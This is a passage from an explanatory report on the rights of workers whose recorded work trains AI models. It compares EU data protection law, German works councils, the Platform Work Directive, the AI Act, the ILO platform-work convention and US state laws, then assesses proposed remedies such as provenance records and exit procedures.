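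The lawyer has no consent to withdraw, because the platform pays her to produce rubrics and the legal basis for processing her data is the contract. On paper, she has a better claim to take data with her, because the right to data portability applies only where the legal basis is consent or a contract, which would exclude the office worker's logs. But the right covers only data that the person provided and, as Ekelhart and colleagues point out, not data that the company derived or inferred from it. The platform could also argue that it now owns the rubrics and that they contain the client's secrets.

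Protection under both consent and oversight rules largely ends once a model contains no personal data. In a 2024 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities said that a regulator may order a company to delete a model it built on unlawfully processed data. But if nobody can recover personal data from the model, the GDPR does not apply to the model's use. A model can learn from a lawyer to cap liability at twelve months' fees without containing any information about her. The GDPR protects her personal information but not the scarcity of her skill, which her bargaining power depends on.

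Regulators can fine companies heavily, but the people they harm may receive very little compensation. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. In 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to an employee whose employer, for a test of personnel software, had given its parent company more of his data than a works agreement allowed.

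### Works councils in Germany

A works agreement is a contract between an employer and a works council, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, even if the employer does not plan to use it for monitoring. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee made up of equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair decides. If the employer goes ahead anyway, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

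This is the strongest right the office worker has, since a screen logger clearly counts as monitoring. She cannot use it alone, but her council could insist that the recordings not be used for training, or that the logger cover only a short list of programs. It could also ask for something in return for its agreement. The employer has to pay for an expert when the council needs to assess an AI system.

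However, this right depends on whether the employer can monitor staff. In 2024 a Hamburg court allowed an employer to let staff use ChatGPT without the council's agreement, because staff used private accounts and the employer could not see what they did. Only about two in five private-sector employees in Germany have a council. The lawyer has none, because freelancers are not part of the workforce that elects one.

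### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) covers online work in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, though lawmakers mainly had delivery riders and drivers in mind. Its data rules also protect people who are not employees. The directive applies to platforms that organise paid work at a client's request and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. An intermediary that hires experts and tracks their hours with software would probably qualify.

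The lawyer could then demand a written explanation of what the platform monitors, why, and who receives the data. The platform would only have to name "categories of recipient", so it could write "AI developers" and keep the client's name secret. She could also have her ratings and reviews sent free to a rival platform, which would help her prove the quality of work she isn't otherwise allowed to discuss. A human would have to make any decision to close her account.

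The platform would also have to give the people working through it a way to contact one another privately, and it could not read their messages. This may increase their bargaining power more than the data rights would, because contractors on different projects currently have trouble finding out who else works for the same buyer.

If the facts show that the platform directs and controls the lawyer's work, the law presumes that she is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Her employee status matters because the directive gives employees' representatives the right to be consulted on new monitoring systems. On platforms with more than 250 workers in a country, those representatives can also get an expert at the platform's expense. But nothing in the directive stops the platform from selling the rubrics to train a model. The directive doesn't help the office worker, because her employer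 is not a platform.

All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write these rules into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Simet and Bacciarelli name Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having met it, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, adds Lithuania. Germany had not published a draft law. Since a directive does not normally bind private companies until a country passes its own law, a lawyer in Milan can use these rights sooner than a lawyer in Munich. The Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a late whistleblower law, but the workers do not receive the money.

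### The AI Act and the new platform treaty

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does little for either person. Its stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, which at work means systems that select, evaluate or manage people, so they don't cover a model that learns to review contracts. Ekelhart and colleagues note that even for high-risk systems, the duty to keep records concerns the system as a whole, not the people whose work went into it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but the lawyer could not tell from a summary whether the data included her rubrics.

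According to Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects workers' rights to information, consultation and collective bargaining. But Marciniak adds that the Charter binds EU institutions and governments applying EU law, and does not let workers bring a claim over every company decision.

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions and the United States against, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The treaty, *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), covers data labelling and other online work, whether or not the worker is an employee. Where the treaty applied, the lawyer could ask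 a platform to let her see her personal data, or to correct or erase it. The platform would also have to tell her about automated monitoring before she started work.

ILO Convention No. 193 limits the reuse of data less strictly than the GDPR does, ruling out only reuse that is incompatible with "the rights and protections set out in this Convention". In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026), De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, gives using data to identify union organisers as an example of incompatible reuse. Training a model to do a recorded lawyer's job does not clearly violate any right in the treaty.

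This caution came partly from the negotiations. According to the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales (2026), employers argued that regulating technology was outside the ILO's mandate and could hinder innovation. De Stefano had drafted detailed procedures for bargaining over automated systems, but the final text asks governments to take "appropriate measures" for the responsible use of these systems. The negotiators also ran out of time to finish more detailed guidelines. The treaty takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, and binds only those that do.

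### The United States

If both people moved to Ohio, they would lose most of these rights. Federal wiretapping law has exceptions for consent and ordinary business use, which generally allow employers to monitor their own computers. The office worker could demand very little unless she had a union. Her employer might then have to bargain before introducing the logger, since the federal labour board decided in 1997 that hidden cameras at work were a subject for bargaining.

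Some states require more. New York employers must notify new employees in writing about electronic monitoring and get them to acknowledge it. They don't have to say in the notice that the logs will train a model. The penalty is at most \$500 for a first violation and \$3,000 for a third. Connecticut and Delaware also require notice. In California, larger companies must tell both employees and contractors what personal information they collect and why. Both can ask for its deletion, though the exceptions are broad. Illinois requires written consent for face scans and fingerprints, which could cover the lawyer's identity check but not her rubrics.

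If a platform lied to the lawyer about what it would do with her work, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the lie as a deceptive practice. In 2021 the agency made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete algorithms the company had developed from users' photos. Deleting the whole system avoids the difficulties of unlearning, but regulators are unlikely to use such a drastic remedy often. So far it has protected consumers more than workers.

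### Proposed rules and their costs

Requiring notice of purpose would cost little. It would let people ask for more money before they are recorded, which was worth 20 to each worker in the earlier example where the AI adds up three workers' records, but it would do little for people who cannot afford to leave. Employers may not know every later use when they start recording, but they could announce the uses they know about and give new notice before adding one. A purpose such as "improving our AI" should not be enough, because a lawyer could not tell from it whether the model will review contracts.

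Separate, paid consent would take recording out of the general employment contract and let people refuse to be recorded. The fee may cost an employer less than the risk that people later withdraw and make the dataset less dependable. Under the GDPR, processing done before someone withdraws consent remains lawful, which reduces this risk but also makes withdrawal less valuable. Consent protects each person's privacy better than it protects a profession's pay, because a developer may need only a few volunteers.

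Joint decisions address this problem within one workplace. Consultation is weaker, because the employer can listen to objections and then start recording anyway. A German employer that needs the works council's agreement cannot record while talks continue. Employers can fairly reply that negotiations delay useful tools and that competitors elsewhere will not wait. A council may also agree to recording in exchange for job guarantees that protect current staff but not later recruits. Contractors would first need a legal right to organise. The PRO Act, an American bill that the Economic Policy Institute supports, would extend that right to many of them.

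A duty to keep provenance records would make most of the other rules enforceable. Ekelhart and colleagues want systems to log each contribution as it arrives and record who made it, its source and purpose, how confidential it is, how engineers transform it, and which later systems use it. If 200 agents each make 20 corrections a day for 250 days, and each record takes one kilobyte, a year's records take up only about a gigabyte, so storage would cost little. The main expense would be changing every program that handles the data, including outside vendors' programs.

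These records could also harm the people they are meant to protect. A list of who taught the AI the most would show managers whose knowledge they already have, and so whom they could more safely dismiss. Separating the data from people's names, as Meta did, prevents this but also makes it impossible for people to withdraw their data. A works council or an outside trustee could hold the key that links names to contributions, so that managers could not use it to rank people.

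Audits of later use would check whether a company kept its promises, such as a promise to keep security logs out of training sets. Testing the model would not be enough, because Ekelhart and colleagues note that no method for inferring whether a model trained on a particular text offers guarantees. An auditor would have to rely mostly on the company's own training records, and a dishonest company could leave something out. Companies will also object to revealing trade secrets. The Platform Work Directive offers one solution by letting courts order the disclosure of confidential evidence as long as they protect it.

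Limits on successor models would require a company to ask again before passing a capability on to its next model. The lawyer could license her rubrics for one model only. The developer would then have to come back to her, which would give her the same advantage experts have when a firm pays for their teaching in instalments. But the developer would never pay her more than it costs to hire another lawyer to write new rubrics. It could also train the next model on the old one's answers, which may contain no trace of her rubrics. And if every contributor could block a successor, one refusal would waste everyone else's work, so a group would have to set the limit for a whole dataset.

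Under an exit procedure, the company would list a departing person's contributions, divide them between the person and itself, export or delete what it can, and record what it cannot remove. Suppose the assistant's memory includes a note that a named supplier accepted a higher liability cap in exchange for faster payment. A departing lawyer could take the general lesson, that offering faster payment can secure a higher cap, and the firm would keep the supplier's name and the terms. Ekelhart and colleagues think software could split such notes as it writes them, but they leave open whether it could do so reliably. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of 600 notes would need 20 hours for every departure.

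Unlike withdrawal, an exit procedure that let the lawyer take their working notes and prompts to a new firm could improve their outside option, because they would be worth more there. The old firm would keep whatever its model had already learned, and the new firm could also start training on the notes once the lawyer loaded them into its assistant.
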